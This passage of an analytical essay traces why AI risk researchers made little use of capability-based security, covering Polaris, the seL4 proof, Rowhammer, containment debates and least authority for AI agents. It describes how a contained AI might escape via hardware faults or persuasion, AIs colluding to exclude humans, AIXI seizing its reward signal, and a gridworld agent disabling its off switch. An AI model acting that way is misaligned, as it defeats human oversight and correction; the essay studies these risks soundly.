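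This design is relevant to the complaint that capabilities require too much work from users. In 2005, after wap posted *Coyotos, A New Security-focused OS & Language* on the technology site Slashdot, one reader replied that mechanisms were not enough, because writing a suitable access policy for any real system was extremely hard. Polaris users wrote hardly any policy, because they granted access just by choosing files. Its developers reported that one executive used Polaris for several days without noticing that they had installed it.

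However, the evidence is thin. About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and a few outsiders had been using the first version since June 2005. The developers say it saved several of them from viruses, but nobody compared them with a similar group that didn't use it.

Polaris also inherited weaknesses from Windows. It did not limit network access, so a virus could still send the open document to a competitor. Windows let any program send commands to another program's window, which let a confined program escape until the developers fixed the flaw in the 2006 version. Many games would not run under Polaris. The blog post *Cool Tech At RSA* called it simple, easy and a likely winner, but directed readers to a discussion of attacks on its isolation. The post ended with the hope that Hewlett-Packard would bring Polaris to market, but in 2006 the company had no plans for a product.

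### The seL4 proof

Polaris depended on Windows, which its developers could not make secure. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, showed that the lowest layer of a system could be made much more secure. They proved the correctness of seL4, a microkernel that controls access with capabilities. A kernel is the part of an operating system with complete control of the machine, so a flaw there can defeat every restriction above it.

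The team wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do in every situation, then proved, with a computer checking each step, that the C code always does exactly that. The kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. The proof rules out every attack that depends on the C code departing from the description, including attacks nobody has thought of. Peterson and colleagues stress that, to the extent that such a proof holds, the security it provides doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is.

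Verifying even a small kernel took a lot of work. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line it covered. The project took about 25 person-years.

According to NICTA slides from 2009, about 12 person-years of that effort went into proving the kernel correct and 10 into general, reusable tools. Testing had found 16 bugs. The proof found 160 more in the C code and about 300 in the design and formal description. These numbers support Dai's low opinion of ordinary software, since careful people had tested a very small program and missed nine-tenths of the bugs in its code. They also show that formal proof could find the bugs that testing had missed.

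NICTA put the cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for a conventional high-level security certification, and estimated that a second such kernel would need only 6 person-years of proof. In 2005, a Slashdot reader had guessed that developing and verifying Coyotos would take tens of millions of dollars. NICTA was advertising its own work, but even if its figures were several times too low, an AI laboratory of the 2010s with a rich donor could have paid for a project of this size.

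Nobody could have paid to verify a whole desktop system in the same way. If effort rises in proportion to length, ten million lines would take about 33,000 person-years at the original rate and 8,000 at the repeat rate. A microkernel makes this unnecessary in principle, because other software, such as the code that runs the disk or the network, can run outside it with limited access. The proof then has to cover only the part that enforces the limits, though someone still has to set those limits sensibly.

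The team's 2009 proof also depended on the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware all working correctly. They later removed the compiler from this list by checking the compiled machine code against the C code.

Peterson and colleagues also report that seL4 had withstood a red-team test, in which hired attackers try everything they can to break into a system, and that no other software had done so. This is encouraging, but it shows only that those attackers did not succeed in the time they had. The proof is better evidence that seL4 would withstand a superintelligence, though it holds only if its assumptions are true.

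| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2004 to 2006 | Least authority can fit ordinary programs and need not burden users | Network access, flaws in Windows, a small trial without a comparison group |
| seL4 proof, 2009 | People can build a kernel whose code has no departures from its description | Hardware, start-up code, covert channels, bad grants of access |
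| Red-team test of seL4 | Skilled human attackers failed | Better attackers, or more time |
| Rowhammer, 2014 | Correct software can fail on faulty hardware | How well better memory chips can prevent it |

### Faults beneath the proof

Rowhammer is a fault in ordinary memory chips. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and manufacturers have packed the charges very close together. If a program reads the same row of memory repeatedly and fast enough, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and change some of their bits. Researchers described the problem in 2014, and in 2015 a team at Google used it to give an ordinary program complete control of a Linux computer.

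A program that uses Rowhammer changes memory it has no right to write to, using only reads that the rules permit. The seL4 proof doesn't rule out this attack, because it assumes that memory keeps whatever the kernel puts there. In a capability system, the changed bits might belong to the kernel's record of who holds which capability. An attacker might therefore gain a capability it was never given, which it couldn't do by reasoning alone.

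Rowhammer is the sort of effect Yudkowsky had in mind in 1998 when he warned that a superintelligence might find physical effects nobody had considered, and he deserves some credit for the warning. But it is a fault in particular chips, and engineers can reduce it with memory that refreshes more often or corrects its own errors. Neither these measures nor any proof about software can guarantee that no other such fault exists.

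Peterson and colleagues also worried about deliberate faults. A manufacturer, perhaps under secret government orders, could build a trapdoor into a processor. As a defence, they suggest that the owner load an openly published processor design onto a reprogrammable chip. The layout would be random and different for each copy, so nobody could know in advance where to put the trapdoor. But they estimate that such a processor would be at least ten times slower than a normal one, and by their 3 per cent rule hardly anyone would use it. A laboratory guarding a dangerous AI might accept the slower speed for the few components that enforce the AI's limits, but not for the AI's own calculations.

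They also predicted that attackers would soon stop relying on stocks of known flaws and use software that analysed its target and found new ones during the attack. They expected this to arrive before AGI and thought that existing systems would not survive it. By 2025 AI systems were finding previously unknown flaws in widely used programs, which makes ordinary sandboxes look less secure than they did in 2009. The implications for verified software are much less clear. The proof of seL4 rules out departures from its formal description, so an AI attacking it would do better to try the hardware, the unverified code, or the people who decide what access to grant.

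The same development could also make attacks enough of a threat that secure design becomes an advantage, as the adoption argument requires. But defenders can use the tools too, and a company that can find and repair flaws in its software more cheaply may see even less need to rebuild it.

### A mindset without the mechanisms

AI risk researchers admired computer security, but what they borrowed from it was mostly a way of thinking. *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a website that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing about AI, describes this way of thinking. It opens with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's remark that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail. Schneier gives the example of a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His first thought was to paint it on someone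 else's valuables and call the police.

Arbital applies this habit to an AI's goals. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts to maximize its reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would control the signal and so train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay made the same kind of discovery as Schneier when he pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal.

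There is also a logical reason for the analogy. To build a bridge, an engineer has to find one design that stands up. To secure a system, she has to find a design against which every possible attack fails:

- Bridge: there is a design *d* such that *d* stands.
- Security: there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a*, *a* fails against *d*.

The second statement is harder to satisfy and much harder to check. Arbital argues that AI safety resembles the second statement, because a powerful AI will search through all the ways of achieving its goal and may find one its designers missed. Researchers should therefore presume that any new scheme is flawed, ask outsiders to review it, and prefer designs simple enough to analyze mathematically.

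In two dialogues from 2017, Yudkowsky contrasted the security mindset with "ordinary paranoia". An ordinarily paranoid programmer blocks each attack she can think of, while someone with the security mindset looks for a design that is safe for simple reasons and on few assumptions. One of his examples is a system that stores only scrambled versions of its users' passwords, which are hard to unscramble, so it has no list of passwords to lose. Capability researchers use the same reasoning when they deny the compiler access to the billing file.

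It was partly reasonable for AI safety researchers to adopt the security mindset without the mechanisms. Access control would not have fixed AIXI's goal, which was wrong regardless of what AIXI could reach. The mechanisms also needed engineers and a system to protect, which the mindset did not. And someone who presumes that every scheme is flawed will naturally presume that containers are flawed too. Arbital illustrates this with the AI-box experiment, saying that most people imagine an AI on an isolated machine giving up, whereas Yudkowsky imagined himself in the box and kept looking for a way out.

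But security engineers drew another conclusion from the same presumption, namely least authority. The engineer looks for a design that keeps the harm small when an attack succeeds, rather than one that defeats every attack. She chooses the design *d* that minimises the largest value of harm(*d*, *a*) over all attacks *a*. Against a superintelligence, that largest value may be everyone's death whatever she does, in which case the two aims are nearly equivalent. They differ greatly against anything weaker.

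The habit of asking for complete protection may have come from cryptography, which supplied many of Arbital's examples and was the part of security that Dai knew best. A cipher either holds or it doesn't, and mathematicians can say something about whether it will, while least authority seems less clear-cut.

The presumption of failure also applies to attempts to give an AI good goals. According to Arbital, nobody yet knew how to solve the whole problem, and most earlier attempts at AI safety had proved incomplete. By 2009 engineers had a machine-checked proof for a capability kernel, with stated assumptions, and nothing comparable existed for any method of giving an AI good values. Researchers had good reason to doubt that security could work, but they worked on giving AI good values despite having at least as much reason to doubt that approach.

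## Two communities with shared members and different problems

People can know each other well and still make no use of each other's work. Many AI risk writers may never have learned what capability security was. They may have learned about it and turned it down. Or the two groups may have been trying to solve different problems, so that neither saw the other's work as an answer to its own. The three explanations predict different writings on each side:

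| Explanation | AI risk writers on capabilities | Capability researchers on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Silence | Proposals for securing AI that AI risk writers never notice |
| Rejection | Mentions, with reasons for dismissing the method | Replies to those reasons |
| Different problems | Little, mostly in passing | Answers to a question AI risk writers had not asked |

If AI risk writers said almost nothing about capability security, it could be because they didn't know about it or because they were working on different problems. Capability researchers' own proposals for AI are therefore more useful evidence.

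### Who knew and who objected

Several of the people who mattered most knew about capability security, so ignorance doesn't explain why they didn't pursue it. Dai had read about Miller's work by 2009, and Babcock and colleagues listed Capsicum in 2016. Peterson and colleagues recommended capability-based security by name in their 2017 paper and thanked Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy for comments. The acknowledgment doesn't show how closely either man read the draft, but by then both had come across the idea in a paper about AGI.

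Miller also presented his ideas to the Extropians, speaking on "Computer Security as the Future of Law" at the Extropy Institute's Extro 3 conference in 1997. Yudkowsky was very active on the Extropians list in the late 1990s, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), but this doesn't show that he attended the talk. People who joined later, or who read about AI risk without following the lists, may plausibly not have known about Miller's ideas.

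There is little evidence that the AI risk community rejected capability security. In the clearest case, Dai's 2009 comment, he considered the object-capability model and gave it a low priority. Most other dismissals were about AI boxes in general. Capability researchers rejected Friendly AI much more openly. In 2024, Miller said he didn't believe "at all" in having philosophers write down a function that encodes what benefits humanity (transcript of Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024*, 2025).

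### Proposals from 1986 to 2019

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) suggested that "AI systems can control AI systems", much as institutions already restrain other institutions. Suppose three AIs from different builders each check the calculations for a bridge and cannot communicate with each other. A false result gets through only if all three make the same mistake or independently choose the same lie. The engineer doesn't have to trust any one of them, but does have to prevent them from communicating, which is an access control problem.

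In their three papers of 1988, Miller and Drexler called computing systems organised as markets "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs would own storage and processor time and charge one another for services. A reference then works like a property right, because a program can use only what someone has handed or sold to it. Miller said in the 2024 conversation that the work began in 1983, which was well before the Extropians list.

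One of these papers contains a thought experiment that Peterson and colleagues quote at length. In it, someone puts an ecosystem in a box, passes problems and rewards through a window, and measures the ecosystem's intelligence by the problems it solves. An ecosystem of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy but will mostly ignore the reward. A person can solve many more problems, and an industrial civilization can solve vastly more than a person. Miller and Drexler used the box to measure intelligence, and they cared about what a large group of separate minds could do together.

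Stiegler's talk on the "SkyNet virus" came closest to the usual story of an escaped AI. Van Roy (2004) posted its abstract on the programming-language forum Lambda the Ultimate, under the title *The SkyNet Virus*. In the film *Terminator 3*, the AI SkyNet spreads across the world's computers until nobody can destroy it. According to the abstract, the fault lies in the authority that computers grant "even silly programs like Barbie Fashion Designer", and least authority would stop both human attackers and SkyNet.

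The proposal was to strengthen the computers SkyNet would invade. The abstract doesn't discuss confining SkyNet to the machine where it began. It also assumes that an AI would exploit the same flaws as a criminal, which is reasonable for an AI spreading through software but leaves out persuasion.

The programmers who replied on the forum hardly mentioned AI, although the talk had an AI in its title. They asked which languages supported capabilities, how to withdraw access and whether anyone would pay for security. One objected that, in the film, SkyNet's nuclear war would have destroyed the office computers it was running on. Another described the capability community he knew as "quite small".

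Drexler's later work dealt more directly with what a single AI should be able to do. In 2015 he proposed distilling the abilities of a superintelligent system into versions that apply only to particular fields. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described a related approach, in which people could get very advanced AI as a collection of services with bounded tasks instead of building one agent that does everything. This resembles least authority, since each service has a narrow job. But a narrow job limits access only if something enforces the limit, and the report was mainly about how people might organise AI development rather than how an operating system should grant rights.

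### Civilization as the superintelligence

Miller has said that reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* provoked his joint work with Duettmann and Peterson, which led to their book *Gaming the Future*. He credited Bostrom with starting many of the conversations, but thought *Superintelligence* described a permanent dictator over everyone and then asked philosophers to make the dictator kind. He called this "totalitarian", but admitted that he was exaggerating for clarity.

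In their 2017 paper, Peterson and colleagues present the alternative as a range of options for discussion, without claiming that these form one strategy. They want to avoid centralised solutions to the risks of nanotechnology and AGI. They regard today's cyber attacks as a small subset of what an AGI could do, so a world safe from AGI would also be safe from cyber attack. The reverse doesn't follow, because an AGI might harm people in ways that don't depend on computer flaws.

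Their main claim is that civilization is already a superintelligence, made up of people and machines, that solves problems no individual could. It has no single goal. People mostly deal with each other voluntarily, and they do so only when they expect to gain. Civilization therefore tends towards Pareto-preferred changes, which make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Peterson and colleagues say several times that this tendency is imperfect, but they would rather strengthen it than replace it with a designed goal.

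In the 2024 conversation, Miller applied the same idea to institutions. He called them superintelligences with minds unlike those of humans, and said that until a few hundred years ago most had been tools of terrible oppression. People gradually learned to restrain them with inventions such as the separation of powers, auditing and double-entry bookkeeping. Each divides power and sets rules under which those who share it can work together.

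The comparison has a serious weakness. An institution is made of people, so a ruler who wants to oppress a population needs clerks and soldiers, some of whom may refuse, whereas an AI needs nobody's cooperation once it controls enough machines. Peterson and colleagues also acknowledge Yudkowsky's point that institutions can work no faster than people on tasks that can't be split up. Centuries of experience with institutions are therefore some evidence about AI, but weaker evidence than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

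### Agreement about takeoff

Bostrom thought a hard takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and more dangerous. Peterson and two colleagues agreed on both points but still wanted the world to adopt capability security. This matters for the escape argument, which gives a reason to neglect access control only if takeoff is fast.

They then use the hard takeoff scenario to argue against the plan to give one AI the right goal. If people have enough control over the first AGI to choose its goal, they also have enough to stop it from taking over the world, and should instead use that control to spread the technology among many owners, whose AIs would check one another. If people lack that control, the plan to choose its goal fails too.

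The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a benevolent singleton is the only possible use of such control. It doesn't remove the technical problem, because "do not take over" is a goal, or at least a restriction, that designers have to build into the AI correctly, though it might be easier to specify than everything people value. Spreading the technology helps only if the resulting AIs differ. A thousand copies of an AI with a bad goal would all have that goal, and they may cooperate with each other more readily than with people. In a hard takeoff, the first AGI could be far ahead before anyone else had one to check it with.

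### Safety without settled philosophy

Peterson and colleagues also object to making safety depend on progress in moral philosophy. Designers have to know what people want, or would want if they were wiser, to choose a goal for a superintelligence. Philosophers have disagreed about such questions for thousands of years. Bostrom himself called the task "philosophy with a deadline", and Peterson and colleagues expect the technology to arrive before philosophers settle these questions.

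Peterson and colleagues borrow from Karl Popper, who argued that political philosophy had spent too long asking who should rule and should have asked whether there had to be a single ruler. Their model is the United States Constitution, whose framers had to create a powerful institution out of people they didn't trust and tried to prevent tyranny without first agreeing on an ideal society. Peterson and colleagues call this "depessimizing", meaning that designers avoid the worst outcomes and leave the best one undefined.

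The approach appeals to security engineers, who usually know what must not happen before they know what everyone wants. But someone still has to decide which interactions count as voluntary. If an AI uses arguments a man can't answer to persuade him to sign away his house, he has consented. Institutional rules don't settle whether the AI wronged him, which is the kind of question Dai raised with his fortress.

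Voluntary exchange also doesn't protect people who have nothing to exchange. Peterson and colleagues expect AGI to make human skills nearly worthless, so people would need capital to have any standing in the economy. To address this, they revive a proposal from Drexler's 1986 book for a single "Inheritance Day" on which everyone alive receives an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space. They propose holding most of each share in trust at first, because nobody has experience managing such resources.

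Peterson and colleagues asked how people could keep their rights and bargaining power among many AIs, rather than how to confine one AI in a laboratory. Their question doesn't arise if the first AI either saves everyone or kills them. Their answer also depends on someone enforcing people's property rights against AIs much cleverer than they are.

### One technique among six

Economists describe the relation between someone who makes a request and someone who carries it out as one between a principal and an agent. Miller and a colleague, Bill Tulloh, had collected six techniques that principals use to bring an agent's decisions into line with their own interests. The 2017 paper applies them to people, software and AGI. The engineer and the assistant program that answers her mail can illustrate all six:

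| Technique | Its form in the 2017 paper | The engineer's mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Admission control | She chooses an assistant from a supplier she trusts |
| Inspect its internals | Static analysis, which examines a program without running it | She has someone check the code for hidden instructions |
| Allow actions | Least authority | It can read this project's mail and write to two people |
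| Explain the request | Abstraction design | She tells it clearly what to settle and what to leave to her |
| Reward cooperation | Incentives | The supplier earns more if its replies are correct |
| Monitor effects | Reputation feedback | She reads a sample of the replies and drops a bad assistant |

Least authority is one of the six techniques. Peterson and colleagues say that computer security alone misses some of the reasons an agent causes harm, such as an incentive to misbehave. They recommend combining techniques so that each covers weaknesses in the others. For example, a limit on recipients doesn't catch a message that gives the contractor the wrong bolt size, but monitoring might.

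They claim that this approach doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence and so applies to AGI. That is mostly true of least authority, except that an AI could exploit flaws or persuade people in order to obtain access it was never given. The claim is doubtful for the other five. A more intelligent program can be harder to inspect. Incentives work only while the agent needs something its principal can offer. Reputation works only while the agent expects to need the principal's trust again, so an AI that could take everything at once would have little reason to protect its reputation.

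They also underestimated persuasion. They quote Bostrom's warning that an AI on secure hardware might talk its handlers into releasing it, answer that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us", and suggest experiments to measure it. Yudkowsky had played his games years earlier and commented on their draft, but the paper doesn't cite the games. The games were already evidence against their answer, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make it look even weaker.

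### The containment scheme that was missing

AI risk writers spent years judging whether a box could hold a superintelligence. Capability researchers knew more than almost anyone about confining programs, so one would expect at least one of them to have submitted a box. Their proposals set themselves other tasks:

| Year | Proposal | What it was meant to prevent | Part played by access control |
|---|---|---|---|
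| 1986 | Drexler's AIs that check one another | Dependence on any one AI | Implied, to keep them separate |
| 1988 | Miller and Drexler's markets of programs | Interference between programs with different owners | References act as property rights |
| 2004 | Stiegler's remedy for SkyNet | An AI spreading through the world's computers | Least authority for every program |
| 2017 | Peterson and colleagues' many AGIs | A takeover by one AI or one group | A secure base for rules, and one technique of six |
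| 2019 | Drexler's AI services | The need for a single general agent | Narrow tasks, with the mechanism left open |

None of these is a design for using object capabilities to confine a particular AI in a laboratory. The closest is Drexler's early proposal to confine superhuman machines, but it relied on physical isolation or built-in rules. Szabo pointed AI risk writers to Polaris in 2012, but it was a system for office software.

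Peterson and colleagues did not offer a box because they expected other people to build and release their own AGIs. Only the rules that other systems enforced would limit those AGIs, and the rules would be no stronger than the security of the computers those systems ran on. A box protects everyone from one AI for as long as its owners keep it contained, while secure computers protect their own users from every AI, including those that nobody tried to contain.

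The two groups used some of the same words for different purposes. The 2017 paper discusses "confinement" and "tripwires" in a passage about detecting secret weapons programmes. Automatic monitors would watch laboratories and could show people what they saw only if it met criteria agreed in advance. The confinement protects people's privacy from the monitors, and the tripwire releases information, whereas Bostrom's tripwires shut an AI down.

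This strongly supports the explanation that the two communities were working on different problems. AI risk writers asked how to make one superintelligence safe, while capability researchers asked how to let many parties that don't trust one another cooperate without any of them gaining control. Each group seldom offered an answer to the other's question, so neither had much to dismiss.

The difference between the two problems doesn't entirely excuse the neglect, because they share techniques. A kernel that protects a hospital's computers from an outside AI can also stop an AI in a laboratory from reaching the monitoring log. Someone interested in containment could have used the technique without engaging with the politics, as Babcock and colleagues began to do with Capsicum.

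Fear of a singleton, which drove Miller on the capability side, was also familiar on LessWrong. In a comment on the LessWrong post *singletons rule ok*, one reader wrote that any government with absolute power terrified him, and that a singleton is an absolute power however people control it. The fear led people there to argue about who would rule, but it didn't require them to study access rights.

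### Venues, money and careers

Capability researchers published mostly for other computer scientists. *Paradigm Regained* appeared in the proceedings of an Asian computing conference, and Miller presented the six techniques in a keynote at a European conference on object-oriented programming. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) reviews research on formal definitions of the model, proofs of its security properties, and ways to isolate untrusted web applications. Contributing to this research required a theorem or a working system, and researchers could test a system on the millions of untrusted programs that run in web browsers.

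Miller's career followed the same path. Foresight Institute's *Mark Miller* describes him as a former Google research scientist, a member of the committee that maintains the JavaScript standard, and chief scientist of Agoric, a company named after his 1988 papers. These roles gave him a chance to change software that billions of people use, but little reason to write a containment plan for a machine that didn't exist yet.

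AI risk writers depended more on donors. Peterson and colleagues name Musk, Tallinn and Peter Thiel among the philanthropists who rated AI as the most important problem facing humanity, or one of the most important. Peterson and colleagues wrote the 2017 paper, with funding from the Foresight Institute, for the First Colloquium on Catastrophic and Existential Risk, organised by an institute for risk sciences at the University of California, Los Angeles. The colloquium was not a usual venue for either field, so a security engineer or a machine-learning researcher could have kept up with their own conferences and never seen the paper.

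Larger sums came with OpenAI in 2015, when Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged a total of $1 billion. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, added $30 million in 2017. Altman expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor, and he had looked for guidance in James Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention. His view is close to Drexler's idea of 1986, and Peterson and colleagues cite it with approval. But Altman's version concerned who would have AI and left out what access each AI should have.

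The money helped bring in machine-learning researchers, many of whom had never belonged to the Extropians or to capability circles. Their training taught them to change a system's behaviour by changing what it learned. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities wrote in 2016, discusses a cleaning robot that should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of delicate electronics. One remedy it considers is to penalise the robot during training for getting into positions where it could do a lot of damage, whereas a capability engineer would have started by not giving the robot a key to the room.

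For these newcomers, ignorance of capability research is a plausible explanation, perhaps the best one. They had no old acquaintance to tell them about E, and their conferences didn't cover it. The venues have since become less separate. By 2026, *Securing Agents with Tracked Capabilities* had appeared at an ACM conference on AI and agentic systems, and *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), on protecting AI coding agents, cites it together with Miller and Shapiro.

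### Yudkowsky and Miller in 2025

In September 2025 the Foresight Institute released *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour debate moderated by Peterson and subtitled "Similar premises, opposite conclusions". Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty banning anyone from building a superintelligence. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* (2025), Miller argued that such a pause would make a singleton more likely, which he considered the greatest danger.

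Yudkowsky's position had changed a great deal since 2001, when he hoped to build a Friendly AI himself. Miller's had changed much less, and he still wanted to spread power among many parties and preserve human institutions while AI developed.

They did discuss capability systems. The Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the chapter list includes seL4 and its proofs, strategies for plausible security, and using operating systems against a superintelligence. The published summary also mentions Rowhammer. Chapters with titles about operating systems, computer security or cryptographic separation take up about half an hour. Chapter titles are only a rough guide, but they suggest that most of the conversation was about other subjects.

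More than half an hour went to whether human organisations are more intelligent than individuals. One chapter covers a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move over the internet. The result is slight evidence against the view that a large group is always cleverer than its best member, though voting on chess moves is a poor model of how a civilization divides its work.

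Another half hour of the debate covered coalitions, bargaining and the possible exclusion of humans. This is probably the hardest question for Miller's side. Miller said in 2024 that safety would come from having many kinds of minds with different goals, each a minority that had to seek cooperation with the rest. But AIs with different goals might find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people. The debate's description links to a mathematical paper about programs that can read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will too. People can't offer such a proof about themselves. If AIs could, they might agree to divide the world and leave humans out.

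Enforcing the ban in Yudkowsky's treaty would require an authority that can inspect and stop every project that might break it, and an authority with that much reach begins to resemble the concentrated power Miller fears. Miller also doubts that controls on information can last. He noted in 2024 that open-source AI models were already outside most proposed controls, and concluded that a lasting solution has to work even when dangerous ideas are public.

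Miller's alternative needs secure computers, though, and he doesn't think the world has them. He said in the same conversation that existing machine learning and program analysis could already bring down civilization through its insecure infrastructure. Replacing that infrastructure would take years, so a pause might help his plan, but only if people used the time to rebuild. His account of why secure software doesn't spread gives little reason to expect that they would.

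On one point Miller had moved towards the question Dai raised in 2012. He described the Norm Hardy Prize, a Foresight Institute award named after the engineer who wrote *The Confused Deputy*, as addressing an "alignment problem in the small". Engineers know how to build systems that are secure in their own terms, he said, but they don't yet know how to make sure that a person who authorises an action understands it. If the bridge engineer misreads a request and clicks "allow", the system will carry out something she didn't want. Dai had said that security could not avoid the subject of people's goals. Miller rejected the larger project of giving an AI human values, but he encountered the same subject in the design of user interfaces.

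## The lack of deployed AI agents to secure

Until about 2022, hardly any AI system in ordinary use needed to open a person's files, read their email or act for them on the web. Users therefore had few requests for access to misread, and AI safety researchers may have neglected access control because they had little to apply it to.

Under least authority, a program should hold exactly the rights it needs for its task. To apply this rule, someone has to know the program, the task and the resources on the machine. Hardy knew all three for the Tymshare compiler, but nobody in 2005 knew any of them for a superintelligence.

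### Three access lists

AI systems from 2000 to 2020 also had access lists, but most were short. The table compares two typical systems of that period with a later assistant.

| | Image classifier | Game-playing system | Assistant with mail, files and a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Label a photo | Win the game | Whatever the user asks for next |
| Needs to read | The photo and the numbers it learned in training | The board or screen, and the score | Some of the mail, some files, some websites |
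| Needs to change | One label | The next move | Sent mail, files, forms on websites |
| When the list changes | Almost never | When the game changes | With every request |
| What remains to decide | Who receives the label | How to isolate the game's software | Nearly everything |

In 2015, an image classifier often ran with all its user's rights, like Langley's text editor. Restricting those rights would have been sensible, since a malicious photo might exploit a bug in the code that decodes images. But photo viewers have the same problem, and an engineer would have needed only a few minutes to list the permissions the classifier needed.

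*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) mentions that an agent playing Super Mario could in principle run arbitrary code using only the game's controls. The remedy is to isolate the software that runs the game, as with any other buggy program.

Some AI systems of the period had real power, such as programs that traded shares or controlled machinery. But their tasks were fixed, so engineers could decide on their access in advance. A trading program, for example, always needs a price feed and the right to place orders up to some limit.

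An assistant's task changes all the time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which someone has to limit its access. Suppose the engineer asks her assistant to look up the price of 20-millimetre bolts and mail it to the contractor:

- *Tools:* it needs the browser and the mail program, but no files.
- *Individual calls:* it needs the mail program only after it has found a price.
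- *Arguments:* it may write to the contractor alone, and may look at suppliers' sites but not place an order.
- *Data:* it needs the contractor's address, but not the rest of her address book.
- *Delegation:* if it passes the search to a second program, that program needs the browser but not the mail.

An hour later she asks it to tidy up her old drawings, and it needs to change files but not send mail. If she has 5,000 files and 200 contacts, she would have to make 10,200 decisions to settle separately whether it may read each file, change each file and write to each contact, and many of those decisions depend on the task. She could grant everything once, but *G* would then have to cover every task she might ever set, and the assistant could delete her drawings while it looked up bolts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that developers are tempted to do this because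 flexibility makes agents valuable.

It is also unclear who should write the list. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no developer to set its access policy, only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. Polaris avoided this problem because its users granted access by picking a file, but an assistant is useful largely because it finds the file itself.

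A language model without tools is much closer to the classifier, since it receives and returns text. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) tried to apply least privilege inside such a model and found that the main obstacle was defining "access". They suggest treating the internal computation that a request can reach as the privilege, so that lowering the privilege reduces what the model can do. This new use of the principle had no obvious counterpart in the access control of 2010.

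### Harm inside a simulated task

Machine-learning researchers working on AI safety in these years mostly studied the objectives of AI systems. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended harm from poor design, and traced them to a wrong objective, an objective that takes too many resources to check often, or bad behaviour during learning. They also observed that systems that only make recommendations have fairly limited potential for harm, while systems that control things directly can do damage people may be unable to correct. They evidently understood that a system's access mattered, but their proposals were mainly about objectives.

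"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how close AI safety research could come to capability security. For the robot with the bucket of water, it considers a penalty on "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what happens next. Empowerment is the largest possible value of *I*(*A*; *S*), the information that the agent's actions *A* and the later state *S* of the world carry about each other. A robot locked in a small room has little empowerment, and one with a key has more.

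Amodei and colleagues then explained why this penalty would fail as it stood. A button that cuts the power to a million homes can only be pressed or not pressed, so it counts as at most one bit. But if someone in the room writes down everything the robot does, the robot's empowerment is as high as it can be. For a robot that can move in four directions, a record of 100 moves would count as up to 200 bits. The penalty might even lead the robot to smash a vase now so that it could not break the vase later.

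An access list deals with the power button more simply. The engineer sees that cleaning doesn't require the button and leaves it off the list. But she has to know that the button exists. Amodei and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work in environments too complicated for anyone to list everything that could go wrong.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions computer security in two places. One sentence suggests using a sandbox to isolate an agent from its reward signal and cites *The AGI Containment Problem*. Near the end, the paper lists security among several neighbouring topics and describes it as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system. Neither passage covers what the system itself should be able to access in order to do its job.

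A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presented eight problems of this kind in nine small simulated environments. The agent moves left, right, up or down on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. It usually earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it did what its designers wanted.

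In one world, a square on the direct route to the goal has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the game. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption. The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world:

- Direct route: 50 − 8 = 42 points if nothing happens, −100 if the agent freezes, and so −29 on average.
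- Detour by the button: 50 − 12 = 38 points every time.

An agent that maximises its points will disable its off switch if being interrupted would lose it points. When Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, A2C learned to press the button that disabled the switch, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions.

A capability engineer would make this agent safe by putting the button out of reach. But Leike and colleagues wanted to study how to build an agent that leaves its off switch alone even when it can reach it, and restricting access would remove that problem.

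Even that remedy is unavailable in another world, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The agent earns 45 points if it pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and 43 if it pushes the box sideways. The hidden score deducts 10 points for the corner, leaving 35. Both routes require permission to push the box, so a designer could forbid the bad push only by working out in advance which push was bad.

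Studying objectives made sense in worlds like these, which contain no files, mail or passwords. But Leike and colleagues built the worlds and chose what to leave out. They noted that learning theory usually treats an agent and its surroundings as strictly separate, connected only by a fixed set of actions and observations, and that this is false of a program running on a real computer. Containment research tries to approximate that separation. Leike and colleagues instead studied an agent that can damage its own behaviour by drinking whisky, which is another consequence of the lack of separation. They thanked both Drexler and Bostrom for feedback, so the two circles were again in contact.

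### Untrusted programs in the 1990s

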